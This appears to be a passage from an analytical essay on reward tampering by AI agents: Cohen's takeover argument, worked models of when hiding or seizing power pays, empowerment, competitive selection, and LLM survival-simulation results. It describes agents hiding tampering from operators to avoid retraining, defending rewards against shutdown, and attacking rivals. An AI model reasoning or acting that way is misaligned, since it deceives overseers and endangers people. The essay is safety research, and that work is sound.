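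The argument in the 2022 paper covers agents that learn about their goal from observations, even if those observations don't include a numerical reward. Cohen gives the example of an assistant that learns what to do from hearing a person say "perfect, that's great" and could interfere with what its microphone picks up. The direct-learning agent described earlier avoids the problem only because its designers tell it how the user's data depend on what the user wants.

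### Six assumptions

Cohen sets out the argument in the interview as six assumptions, and he is fairly open about where they fail.

| | Assumption | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a person would | A system that does one narrow task by a learned routine |
| 2 | It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information | An agent that someone has deliberately designed to plan differently |
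| 3 | It doesn't start out strongly biased towards the distal model | A chess program |
| 4 | Testing the two models costs little | An agent that counts only its next few rewards |
| 5 | Some course of action would give it enough power to secure its reward | An agent sealed off from the rest of the world |
| 6 | It can beat less capable opponents, including people, in any contest that it is possible to win | Cohen offers no exception |

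The plausibility of the third assumption depends heavily on the task. For a chess program, the distal model, in which reward comes from winning, is short. The proximal model has to include a planet, a computer that simulates the game, and some way of reaching that computer by moving pieces. A rational chess program would spend no time on the proximal model. But an agent whose work requires it to understand cameras and computers already has them in its model of the world, so the proximal model adds very little. The assumption therefore becomes more plausible as the agent's work becomes more general.

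The second and fourth assumptions concern whether the test is worth the trouble. Suppose the cleaning robot earns an average of 0.6 per step by mopping, and could earn 1 with a photograph over the lens if the proximal model is true. Suppose also that a test costs it one unit of reward. If the robot gives the proximal model a probability $p$ and plans $m$ steps ahead, it gains by testing when

$$0.4\,m\,p>1.$$

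$p$ has to exceed one quarter over ten steps, but only 1 in 400 over a thousand. These thresholds leave out the chance that the manager catches the robot at it. In Cohen's own example of a test that isn't worthwhile, the agent cares about its next five rewards and considers one hypothesis a billion times more likely than the other.

All of this assumes that the agent pursues reward, which experiments on trained systems leave open. Cohen replies that a system could hardly collect far more reward than any person could unless it was trying to.

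### From controlling the signal to guarding it

The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* summarizes the argument using the example of an agent that gets a reward whenever a camera detects a smile. The agent glues a photograph of a smiling person onto the camera and becomes addicted to short-circuiting its sensors, "much like a heroin addict". But the summary adds that an advanced agent, unlike the addict, has no reason to become cognitively impaired. It would still choose its actions very effectively, and might eliminate a person who could take the photograph down.

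Cohen then argues that the agent "can always use more energy to make an ever-more-secure fortress" for its sensors. In an article for The Decoder, he and Hutter say that asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling humans could damage the camera. People can't grow food with the energy the agent uses to reduce these risks. Cohen and Hutter conclude that if the agent can gain that much power and would win the contest for energy, it would leave people none to survive on.

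The risks can be extremely small. In the interview, Cohen imagines an agent that can raise its chance of maximal reward over the next million years from $1-10^{-6}$ to $1-10^{-7}$. If failure means losing the whole million years, the improvement is worth $9\times10^{-7}$ of that period, or about 0.9 years of full reward. The agent would still gain more reward than it lost if it had to go without reward for ten months to get the improvement.

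One of the interviewers suggested that an agent clever enough to build a comet defence could more easily break into its own computer and set the memory cell that holds the reward to its maximum. Cohen replied that it would have to both build the defence and change the memory cell. If it only changed the memory cell, people would notice and shut it down, so no model of the world would predict close to the maximum long-term reward.

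The other interviewer asked whether the proximal model mattered to the argument, since the danger seemed to come from the agent's worry that someone might intervene. Cohen partly agreed. An agent convinced of the distal model would try to make the world good, and it too might seek power to make sure that nothing went wrong. Almost any long-term plan that others could disrupt therefore gives an agent a reason to gather resources, whether or not it deludes itself. But self-delusion removes a restraint, because an agent that only needs a smile to appear on camera doesn't have to consider whether a takeover would really satisfy the person smiling, as it would if its reward depended on that person's actual satisfaction.

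### Does the risk ever become small enough to ignore?

A person would stop worrying about comets long before the risk fell to one in ten million. Cohen attributes this to people's intuitive sense that spending energy is bad, and says it is unclear how anyone would build this sense into an agent that simply maximizes reward. An agent whose delusion box takes no effort has no other use for energy, so it would spend that energy on even the smallest reduction in risk.

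This reply works for risk reductions that add no risk themselves, but most real protective measures carry some danger. Cohen makes a similar point elsewhere in the interview. He says that once the agent is nearly certain of maximal reward, it has less reason to do things nobody has done before, such as taking its own computer apart, because something might go wrong. The same applies to building a fortress. If the remaining risk is 1 in 10 billion, a comet defence with a 1 in a billion chance of wrecking the agent's computer makes the agent worse off. The agent should stop expanding when the next measure would add more danger than it removes.

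I don't think the word "always" in Cohen's argument follows from the six assumptions alone. It also requires that there always be another measure whose own risk is smaller than the risk it prevents. The agent could run out of such measures well before it has used every joule on Earth. It could also run out too late to help anyone, since an agent with plenty of energy can use some of it to make its defences safer to build.

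Capping the reward doesn't stop the agent from seeking resources either. If it can get at most 1 per step, its expected total still rises whenever it becomes more likely to receive that 1. Cohen adds that the result would be the same for an agent that maximized its average reward instead of the sum. An agent that instead accepted any plan with at least a 99 per cent chance of full reward wouldn't need the fortress, but its rule wouldn't stop it from building one. The 2022 paper discusses several proposed remedies, including quantilization, imitation learning and risk aversion, and raises its main concerns about each.

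Discounting limits how much reward the agent will give up now to protect later reward. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, all the reward from the thousandth step onwards is worth about 0.4 per cent of a single step's reward today, so the agent would give up no more than that to prevent a comet from arriving then. It would still prevent the comet if it could do so without losing any reward.

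Cohen agrees that a sufficiently short-sighted agent wouldn't behave as his argument predicts. He finds it hard to imagine an agent that cares only about the next hour trying to take over the world. But he adds that if the agent can break the clock that marks the end of the hour, designers should ask how long it would take to do that, not how long it would take to seize power.

### How an agent might divide its effort

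So far the delusion box has cost nothing to use. Suppose instead that running it takes work. The agent puts a share $x$ of its effort into safety and the rest into the box, and its reward at each step is $1-x$. Its risk of death per step is $0.1e^{-5x}$, which is 10 per cent if it makes no effort to stay safe and about 0.07 per cent if it does nothing else. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the value of this policy is

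$$V=\frac{1-x}{1-\gamma\,(1-0.1e^{-5x})}.$$

The numerator is the reward for one step. The denominator accounts for discounting and the chance that the agent doesn't survive to the next step. These figures are invented, but they show how the answer changes with the agent's patience.

| Discount factor $\gamma$ | Best share for safety | Value at that share | Value with no effort on safety | Value if the box takes no effort |
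|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 6.0 | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 0.99 | 0.52 | 27.7 | 9.2 | 94 |
| 0.999 | 0.72 | 75.1 | 9.9 | 598 |

At a discount factor of 0.5, the agent puts all its effort into the delusion box and lasts ten steps on average. At 0.99, it puts about half its effort into safety and lasts about 135 steps. Effort on safety is worthwhile only above a discount factor of about 0.71.

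The last column describes a box like Ring and Orseau's, which works however the agent divides its effort. Working on safety then loses the agent no reward, so even the impatient agent puts all its effort into it. In this example, whether a self-deluding agent protects itself depends on how patient it is and how much effort the box takes to use.

How well protection works also matters. If the risk were $0.1e^{-x}$, so that all the agent's effort could only cut it from 10 to 3.7 per cent, an agent with a box that takes effort to run would put no effort into safety at any discount factor below 1.

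### Hiding or dominating

An agent can protect itself without harming anyone else. It might build a fortress, but it might also move to a remote place or keep its tampering secret.

Suppose that using the box takes no effort and that a hidden agent faces a 0.1 per cent risk of death at each step. It could instead try to overpower everyone who might interfere. Failure would destroy the agent at once, while success would reduce the risk to 0.01 per cent per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, hiding is worth 91 and a successful takeover 99, so the agent should make the attempt only if the chance of failure is below about 8 per cent. The limit is 0.8 per cent with a factor of 0.9 and 45 per cent with a factor of 0.999. A patient agent would therefore accept a higher chance of failure than an impatient one, but both should hide if a takeover is likely enough to fail.

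In response to proposals for smaller-scale tampering, Cohen argues that people would object and switch the agent off. He therefore doubts that moderately advanced agents would cause moderate catastrophes, since anything that looks bad but falls short of a takeover is a poor way to get long-term reward.

This is a good argument only against half-measures that people would notice. A robot with a delusion box that takes no effort to use can set its reward to 1 and keep mopping. The manager sees a clean floor and has no reason to replace the program. For an agent that can't win a contest with people, the easiest protection may be to remain useful to them. On Cohen's account, this would last only until a takeover became less risky than continuing to depend on people's goodwill.

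How soon that would happen depends on the fifth and sixth assumptions. When an interviewer remarked that powerful groups had tried to take over the world and failed, Cohen agreed that it is very hard. His argument assumes that the agent would be much more capable than those groups and would have enough different actions available for some plan to work. Neither premise is absurd, but the formal result about messages and their meaning doesn't support either one, and the argument needs both to get from guarding a camera to using all the energy on Earth.

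### An agent with nothing to gain outside the room

Cohen had earlier helped design an agent for which the fifth assumption fails. This "asymptotically unambitious" agent is a variant of AIXI that works in a sealed room with a human operator. It can act only by displaying text on a screen, and the operator types in its rewards. The agent counts only the reward it receives before the operator leaves. If a detector finds that information might be leaking out, the episode ends early.

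Suppose the agent could persuade the operator to start a company that would one day buy it more computers. The operator would have to leave the room to do so, and by then the agent would have collected all the reward that counts toward its objective. In a causal influence diagram, no path leads from the agent's action through the outside world to a reward within the episode, so the agent gains nothing from power over the outside world.

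The word "asymptotically" is needed because the agent has to learn that interfering with the outside world won't help it. At first it might give weight to a hypothesis under which outside events affect its reward. During this period it explores with the help of a human mentor, relying on the mentor less and less. Under a formal assumption that the designers also examined empirically, the agent eventually learns not to expect any benefit from interfering, and it collects reward at least as well as the mentor does.

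The design doesn't prevent tampering, since the agent might still manipulate the operator into giving high rewards for false or useless answers. Cohen considers this bad but not a disaster, because the damage is limited to "the brain of the operator" and the designers can keep adjusting the system until its answers improve. The design is a clear example of how an agent could corrupt its reward without seeking resources.

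Cohen distinguishes the period whose rewards the agent cares about from the period it can learn from, so a short horizon doesn't have to make the agent ignorant. It can use the record of every earlier episode to improve its model of the world while remaining indifferent to the reward in the next one. The drawback is that the agent can do good only through what the person in the room understands.

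In the interview, Cohen also describes a pessimistic agent that treats long-term plans differently. It keeps a set of models that explain its past observations reasonably well, and judges each plan by whichever model predicts the least reward. If the set is large enough, at least one model will predict that a radically new plan, such as seizing the world's energy supply, will go badly. This agent might well continue a form of tampering it already knew was safe, but it would be reluctant to build a fortress that nobody had built before.

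### Keeping options open

Cohen's agent seeks power in order to secure its reward. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, propose a separate reason, which they say could lead an agent to acquire power even when this brings no immediate reward. "Empowerment" measures how much control an agent has over its future. If $z$ is a sequence of actions and $h$ is the history that results, it is

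$$\max_{p(z)} I(z;h),$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, the amount that the resulting history reveals about which actions the agent took. A robot in a corridor with eight unlocked doors, each leading to a different room, can bring about eight distinguishable outcomes with one choice, which is 3 bits of empowerment. A robot locked in a cupboard where every action has the same result has none.

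Hayashi and Takahashi study Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions from a mixture of policies $\zeta$ instead of searching through every possible future. They include a penalty $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\parallel\zeta)$ for the difference between this mixture and the optimal policy $\pi^*$, and show that an approximate form of empowerment equals the mutual information minus the sum of these penalties. As the agent learns, the penalty shrinks towards zero. They take this to mean that the agent maximizes its empowerment, and that universal agents therefore tend to seek power out of curiosity as well as for reward.

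The conclusion seems stronger than the derivation supports. When the penalty reaches zero, only the mutual information remains, and that could be 3 bits in the corridor or zero in the cupboard. A shrinking penalty shows that the agent's predictions of its own actions are approaching the optimal policy, not that the agent moves to places where it has more control. If Self-AIXI ends up behaving like AIXI, as the paper also claims, in the long run it chooses between the corridor and the cupboard by expected reward. The work is purely theoretical, so it includes no experiments that might settle the matter.

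The idea applies more directly to an agent whose designers give it an explicit bonus for empowerment. In a world that can't harm it, Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent gets a reward of 1 at every step after deluding itself, wherever it goes, so it has no reason to prefer the corridor. With even a small bonus for each bit of control, the agent would choose the corridor and might go on to collect keys, tools and electricity, even though nothing threatened its reward.

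But a delusion box can give an agent control as well as reward. Hayashi and Takahashi calculate empowerment from histories, which contain only what the agent observes. A robot that could make the box show any of 256 pictures on command would have 8 bits of control over its next observation without leaving the cupboard. It would have less reason to collect keys, unless its designers had based the bonus on what it could change in the world itself.

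## Would self-deluding agents lose to competitors?

An agent can guard its delusion box, gather resources, and still end up with a tiny part of the total because others gather faster. The usual argument that self-deluding agents will lose in this way has two premises:

1. An agent that spends effort on delusion has less left for growth.
2. Agents that grow faster come to hold a larger share of all resources.

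If both are true, competition will eliminate self-deluding agents or leave them too small to matter.

Reducing Suffering's *How likely is wireheading* argues that wireheading is "evolutionarily maladaptive" for living things, since an addict who cares more about the next dose than about food, sex or power is less likely to pass on genes. The essay extends the point to whole societies. Junk food, films and video games satisfy people without helping them survive or gain power, so a taste for them would put a society at a disadvantage against a species that lacked it. The essay attributes this idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who worried in *The Future of Human Evolution* that in unregulated competition, beings that spend resources on what they value for its own sake would lose ground to beings that spend everything on growth.

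Bostrom's worry applies to much more than self-delusion. A mopping robot that doesn't delude itself isn't growing either, and it keeps running only because people want clean floors and pay for its electricity. A self-deluding agent would therefore lose to agents that put everything into growth, but not necessarily to agents that do their tasks.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies the second premise to AI. He expects companies to copy the designs that do best, and points out that many generations of AI could pass in minutes. Traits that help a system spread would quickly become common, and he thinks they would include deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. Hendrycks's argument is about selfishness, but an agent that hides its tampering and defends its faked signal could have all three traits.

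### Doubts about the premises

The first premise is false for a delusion box that takes no effort to run, such as Ring and Orseau's. But an agent with such a box may grow slowly anyway, because growth can't raise a reward that is already at its maximum. A better premise is that self-delusion removes an agent's reason to grow, though this is true only if growth doesn't also protect the reward.

Tyler, in *The Wirehead Problem*, gives a reason to doubt even that version. Wireheads may need to work to maintain their state, just as heroin addicts need money for the drug and sometimes turn to crime to get it. He agrees that wireheads are usually a minority, but he attributes this to countermeasures such as policing rather than to slower growth. His examples include bank robbers and counterfeiters, who get money without doing the work it is meant to reward.

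Competition can also favor agents that don't delude themselves only if there are others that do. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that advanced systems will guard their goals and measurements against corruption. If so, there may be few capable self-deluding agents for competition to eliminate.

Yampolskiy reviewed the question in 2013 and concluded that wireheading in highly capable self-improving systems was still an unsolved problem, although many people believed that such machines would choose not to wirehead. If most capable agents do delude themselves, most of their rivals will too. Competition would then favour the self-deluding agents that protected themselves best.

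### Two per cent and three per cent

Suppose that two agents start with equal resources, and that an agent putting all its effort into growth gets 3 per cent larger each period. One does this. The other spends a third of its effort on its delusion box and grows by 2 per cent. After $t$ periods, the slower agent's share of the total is

$$\frac{1}{1+(1.03/1.02)^t}.$$

| Periods | Slower agent's size, relative to its start | Its share of the total |
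|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 7.2 | 27% |
| 300 | 380 | 5.1% |
| 500 | 20,000 | 0.8% |

The slower agent's size relative to its rival halves about every 71 periods. By the end it holds less than 1 per cent of the total, although it is 20,000 times as large as when it started. By its own measure it has lost nothing, because it can't get more than the maximum reward and it has far more than it needs to run the box.

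If the total can't grow, however, an agent that keeps losing share eventually has too little to keep running. Suppose the two agents divide 1,000 units of electricity in the same proportions. The slower agent's supply falls from 500 units to 274 after 100 periods and to fewer than 8 after 500. If its computer needs 10 units, the agent stops running after about 471 periods.

This arithmetic describes only a weak form of natural selection. *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich's reply to Hendrycks, follows the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith in treating selection as a matter of degree. Its marginal cases include empires, which grow at different rates but have no clear moments of reproduction. The two agents are also a marginal case, because growth changes how much each one holds but produces no new agents, and so can't produce a better design.

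Copying weakens selection further. Boudry and Friederich note that AI developers share improvements widely, so a useful trait doesn't stay in the lineage where it first appeared. If, after 100 periods, the slower agent copied a method that let it grow by 3 per cent on two thirds of its effort, it would then keep both its 27 per cent share and its delusion box. The slower agent becomes negligible only if the gap in growth rates lasts for hundreds of periods.

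### Rivals that threaten the signal

The argument so far assumes that the faster agent does not interfere with the slower one's reward. If it might, the slower agent has a reason to keep up.

Suppose the two agents will fight after 100 periods, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of the total at that time. If the self-deluding agent loses, its rival dismantles the box and its reward is 0 from then on. If it wins, it gets a reward of 1 per period forever. Until the fight, it can either maintain its box carefully or neglect the upkeep. Careful upkeep gives a reward of 1 per period, but takes a third of the agent's effort and limits its growth to 2 per cent. If it neglects the upkeep, it can match its rival's growth of 3 per cent, but its average reward falls to 0.9 per period.

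| Discount factor | Value of growing by 2% | Value of growing by 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 73 | 75 |
| 0.999 | 343 | 538 |

The impatient agent in the first row ignores the fight because it gives almost no weight to anything 100 periods away. The other two give up a tenth of their reward for 100 periods to raise their chance of winning from 27 to 50 per cent. With these invented figures, matching the rival is better when the discount factor is above about 0.988. If the box needed no upkeep, growth would not reduce reward, and even the impatient agent would match its rival.

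The argument that self-deluding agents lose is therefore weakest when their rivals are most dangerous. If rivals are harmless, the agent can let its share shrink without losing reward. If they are dangerous and the agent is far-sighted, it should grow about as fast as they do, unless it can protect itself with fewer resources, such as by hiding. However, a far-sighted agent may still lose to a stronger rival, or underestimate the danger until it is too late to catch up.

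Among self-deluding agents, the impatient ones would die out first. After enough fights, most survivors would be agents that planned far ahead and had invested in growth. An observer who saw only the survivors might not realize that they were deluding themselves.

### Death, decline and shutdown

An agent can lose to competitors because it dies, because its share shrinks while it keeps running, or because its operators switch it off or retrain it for not doing its task. A defence that works against one of these may not help against another. For example, the robot that moved to a storeroom reduced its risk of death but did no mopping there, so operators who went looking for it would have had good reason to replace it.

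| Self-deluding agent | Death | Decline in share | Shutdown or retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded | Likely if threats arrive between its checks | Likely, because it also misses opportunities | Likely, because it can't see the task |
| Impatient | Likely if the danger lies beyond its horizon | Likely if growth means giving up reward now | Likely if the task takes effort away from the box |
| Incompetent | Likely in any dangerous place | Likely | Very likely, and usually the first to happen |
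| Patient and clear-sighted | It has a strong reason to prevent this | Likely only if rivals leave its reward alone | Likely only if operators notice and can act |

The comparison to an addict who neglects food and sex fits only the first three of these agents, though it is usually applied to all of them. A blinded agent might last a long time in a safe place, since the prediction-seeking agent can look around if it accepts an occasional wrong guess. An impatient agent might last if its delusion box takes no effort to use. Incompetent agents, such as Metoyer's near-random learners, would fail even without rivals.

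The patient, clear-sighted agent probably faces the greatest danger from its operators. It can expect to notice most rivals in time to prepare for them. But it depends on its operators for electricity and hardware, and they can often inspect its code.

### Selection by operators

People currently decide which AI systems to copy and which to discard. Boudry and Friederich compare this to the domestication of animals, which biologists usually define by who controls breeding. Breeders made many kinds of dog meek and obedient by preventing aggressive ones from breeding. Such selection produces the traits breeders want, which may be the opposite of those that help an animal survive in the wild. Boudry and Friederich quote the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who wrote that a learned system that didn't do what people want would be "severely unfit and soon die out".

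The strongest reason to expect self-deluding systems to lose today is that a company would discard such a system as useless long before a rival could outgrow it. The forum post *Artificial intelligence wireheading* imagines an advanced AI that endlessly raises its own reward number, and suggests that it would "brick" itself, ignoring commands and taking no interest in anything else. Tyler likewise thought that superintelligent machines prone to stimulating their own reward systems would be less reliable and less useful.

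However, operators can select only on what they measure. Suppose a company has 100 cleaning robots. Ten tamper with their reward and have an observed reward of 1 per step, while the other 90 mop honestly and average 0.6. Each year the company keeps the 50 robots with the highest observed reward and makes one copy of each. The number of tampering robots grows from 10 to 20, 40 and then 80, and after four years all 100 tamper. If the company chose which robots to keep by inspecting the floors instead, robots that tampered and stopped mopping would be gone within a year. But robots that tampered and kept mopping would do as well as the honest ones and keep their share.

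When operators choose which agents to keep, they remove the ones they can see are idle. But if they judge agents by a number that the agents tamper with, their choices can spread tampering. Even a careful company may not always inspect the work itself. Hendrycks expects companies to remove human checks in the name of efficiency after the checks have found nothing to correct for months or years.

Boudry and Friederich consider the objection that an AI might work out how people select systems and hide its selfish aims. They reply that an AI must already be selfish to have a reason to hide them, so the objection comes close to assuming what Hendrycks set out to prove. Their reply is weaker for self-deluding agents, because an agent that values its future reward and expects retraining to remove its delusion box has a reason to hide its tampering, even if no evolutionary process made it selfish.

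Selection would work differently if AI systems escaped human control and began to copy themselves. Boudry and Friederich call this "going feral" and agree with Hendrycks that it would be dangerous, because the systems would compete for computing time and money without supervision. The argument against self-deluding agents is also most plausible in this case. Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent maximizes only its own reward, so it gains nothing from copies except perhaps help in guarding its box. Systems that copied themselves at every opportunity could soon outnumber it.

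Even then, selection might not be blind. Boudry and Friederich think intelligent systems could design their own successors. A self-deluding system that foresaw the problem could make copies to defend its reward signal, although it would need a way to stop them from competing with it.

### Inherited rewards

Competition can also act on the reward function that agents inherit. In 1991 the computer scientists David Ackley and Michael Littman described an artificial-life simulation in which rewards evolved instead of being set by the designers. Each simulated creature inherited two neural networks. One, fixed for life, rated how good the creature's situation was. The other chose actions and learned to bring about situations that the first rated highly. Creatures whose inherited ratings led them to food and away from predators tended to live longer and leave more offspring.

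Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto later gave a general account in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* As Metoyer summarizes it, they treat an agent's internal reward as the result of an evolutionary search over reward functions. If $F(h)$ is the fitness of an agent whose life produces the history $h$, the best reward function is

$$R^{*}=\arg\max_{R}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[F(h)\mid\text{the agent learns from }R\bigr].$$

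The agent learns from the reward function $R$ and may find a way to tamper with it. But in the search, $R$ is scored by fitness $F$, so a reward function whose agents delude themselves and neglect everything else will score badly. In nature, fitness depends on actual descendants, and an animal can't increase their number by falsifying a signal, but in a company's search, fitness is another measurement that agents may be able to tamper with.

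Metoyer makes no claim about evolved rewards. But some of the results suggest which rewards an evolutionary search would favour if fitness were the number of training runs, out of 20, in which the agent learns to open the door and reach the goal.

| Reward function | Runs that learned the task |
|---|---|
| Reward for the task only | 11 |
| Task and needs, with no reset button | 20 |
| Task and needs, with a free reset button | 1 |
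| Task and needs, with a price of 0.1 per press | 20 |

If the button carried no penalty and could not be removed, the search would discard the needs and keep only the task reward. If the search could also set a penalty for pressing the button, it would keep both the needs and the task reward. It could not distinguish a missing button from one with a high penalty, since all 20 runs succeeded with either. Some of the agents that incurred the penalty still pressed the button occasionally. This kind of selection eliminates tampering only when it lowers fitness.

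Reducing Suffering suggests several ways in which animals might have evolved similar protection:

- If a drug is common in an animal's surroundings, evolution will eventually favour animals that find it less rewarding.
- Boredom and diminishing returns stop an animal from exploiting a single source of reward until it dies of exhaustion or thirst.
- An animal being chased can't simply decide to believe that it is safe, because its brain has no direct route from conscious control to the connections that store its beliefs. In Metoyer's terms, access to the signal has a very high price.
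- Some animals also value what happens to others. Suppose a parent's utility is its own reward plus half the reward of each of two children. If a delusion would raise the parent's reward from 0.6 to 1 but lower each child's from 0.8 to 0.2, total utility would fall from 1.4 to 1.2, and the parent would refuse.

The essay leaves open whether selection is the main reason wireheading is uncommon, since some agents may be unable to wirehead and others may see that it would defeat their current goals.

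Evolved resistance also depends on how often animals encounter the temptation. Suppose a vulnerable animal leaves no offspring if it finds a certain drug, and one animal in ten finds it. The ratio of vulnerable to resistant animals then halves in about 7 generations. If only one in 10,000 finds the drug, halving takes about 6,900 generations. An agent that evolved where tampering was rare may therefore have almost no resistance to a new and easy form of it. Tyler thinks humans are handicapped by being products of evolution, and that engineers might build agents that resist temptation much better.

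### Simulated competition

A brief search found no formal model or simulation of self-deluding agents competing with others for resources. Existing experiments on tampering, such as Aslanides's maze and the self-grading models in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, mostly involve one agent at a time. Tyler remarks that there is relatively little direct experimental evidence on how to avoid wirehead behaviour, and there is even less on which agents would win such a competition.

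The closest design is in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025), which placed agents controlled by language models on a 30-by-30 grid with patches of energy that grow back. An agent uses 2 units of energy per step when it moves, 1 when it stays still, and 150 to produce offspring. It can share energy, or kill another agent and take that agent's energy. An agent dies if its energy reaches zero. The prompts describe this world and the available actions but contain no instruction to survive.

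When energy was plentiful, agents running GPT-4o-mini reproduced without being told to, and their population grew exponentially over 200 steps with few deaths. Most reproduced soon after they had the 150 units of energy they needed, but a sizeable minority saved much more first. This is like the difference between growing at 2 and 3 per cent, since an agent that waits has fewer descendants at any given time. But the agents all ran the same model and started with identical prompts, so it isn't clear that offspring could inherit a parent's habits, and selection can't build on habits that aren't inherited.

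In another experiment, Masumori and Ikegami limited the population to 60. Agents running GPT-4.1-mini stopped moving around once they had plenty of energy and could no longer reproduce, while agents running GPT-4o kept exploring. The agents that stopped look a little like self-deluding agents that have all the reward they can get, but their energy was real, and they lost no offspring by staying where they were because the population was at its limit.

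Masumori and Ikegami also placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no other source. GPT-4o attacked in 83 per cent of trials, and the two Gemini models in 50 per cent. Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked and shared its energy in 83 per cent of trials. When the prompt described the situation as a game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17 per cent. The percentages are all multiples of one sixth, so there may have been as few as six trials per condition. The large effect of rewording the prompt also makes it doubtful that GPT-4o has a stable drive to survive.

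In a further test, the researchers told agents to fetch treasure along a path that was safe in some trials and crossed lethal poison in others. GPT-4o obeyed in every trial when the path was safe but in only a third when it was poisoned. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro obeyed every time in both cases. None of these models had tampered with anything, so the differences between them show that an agent can neglect its survival without self-delusion.

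The simulation includes competition, reproduction and death, but no delusion box. An agent can't make its energy reading show 500 while its real supply runs down, and it receives no reward that it could falsify.
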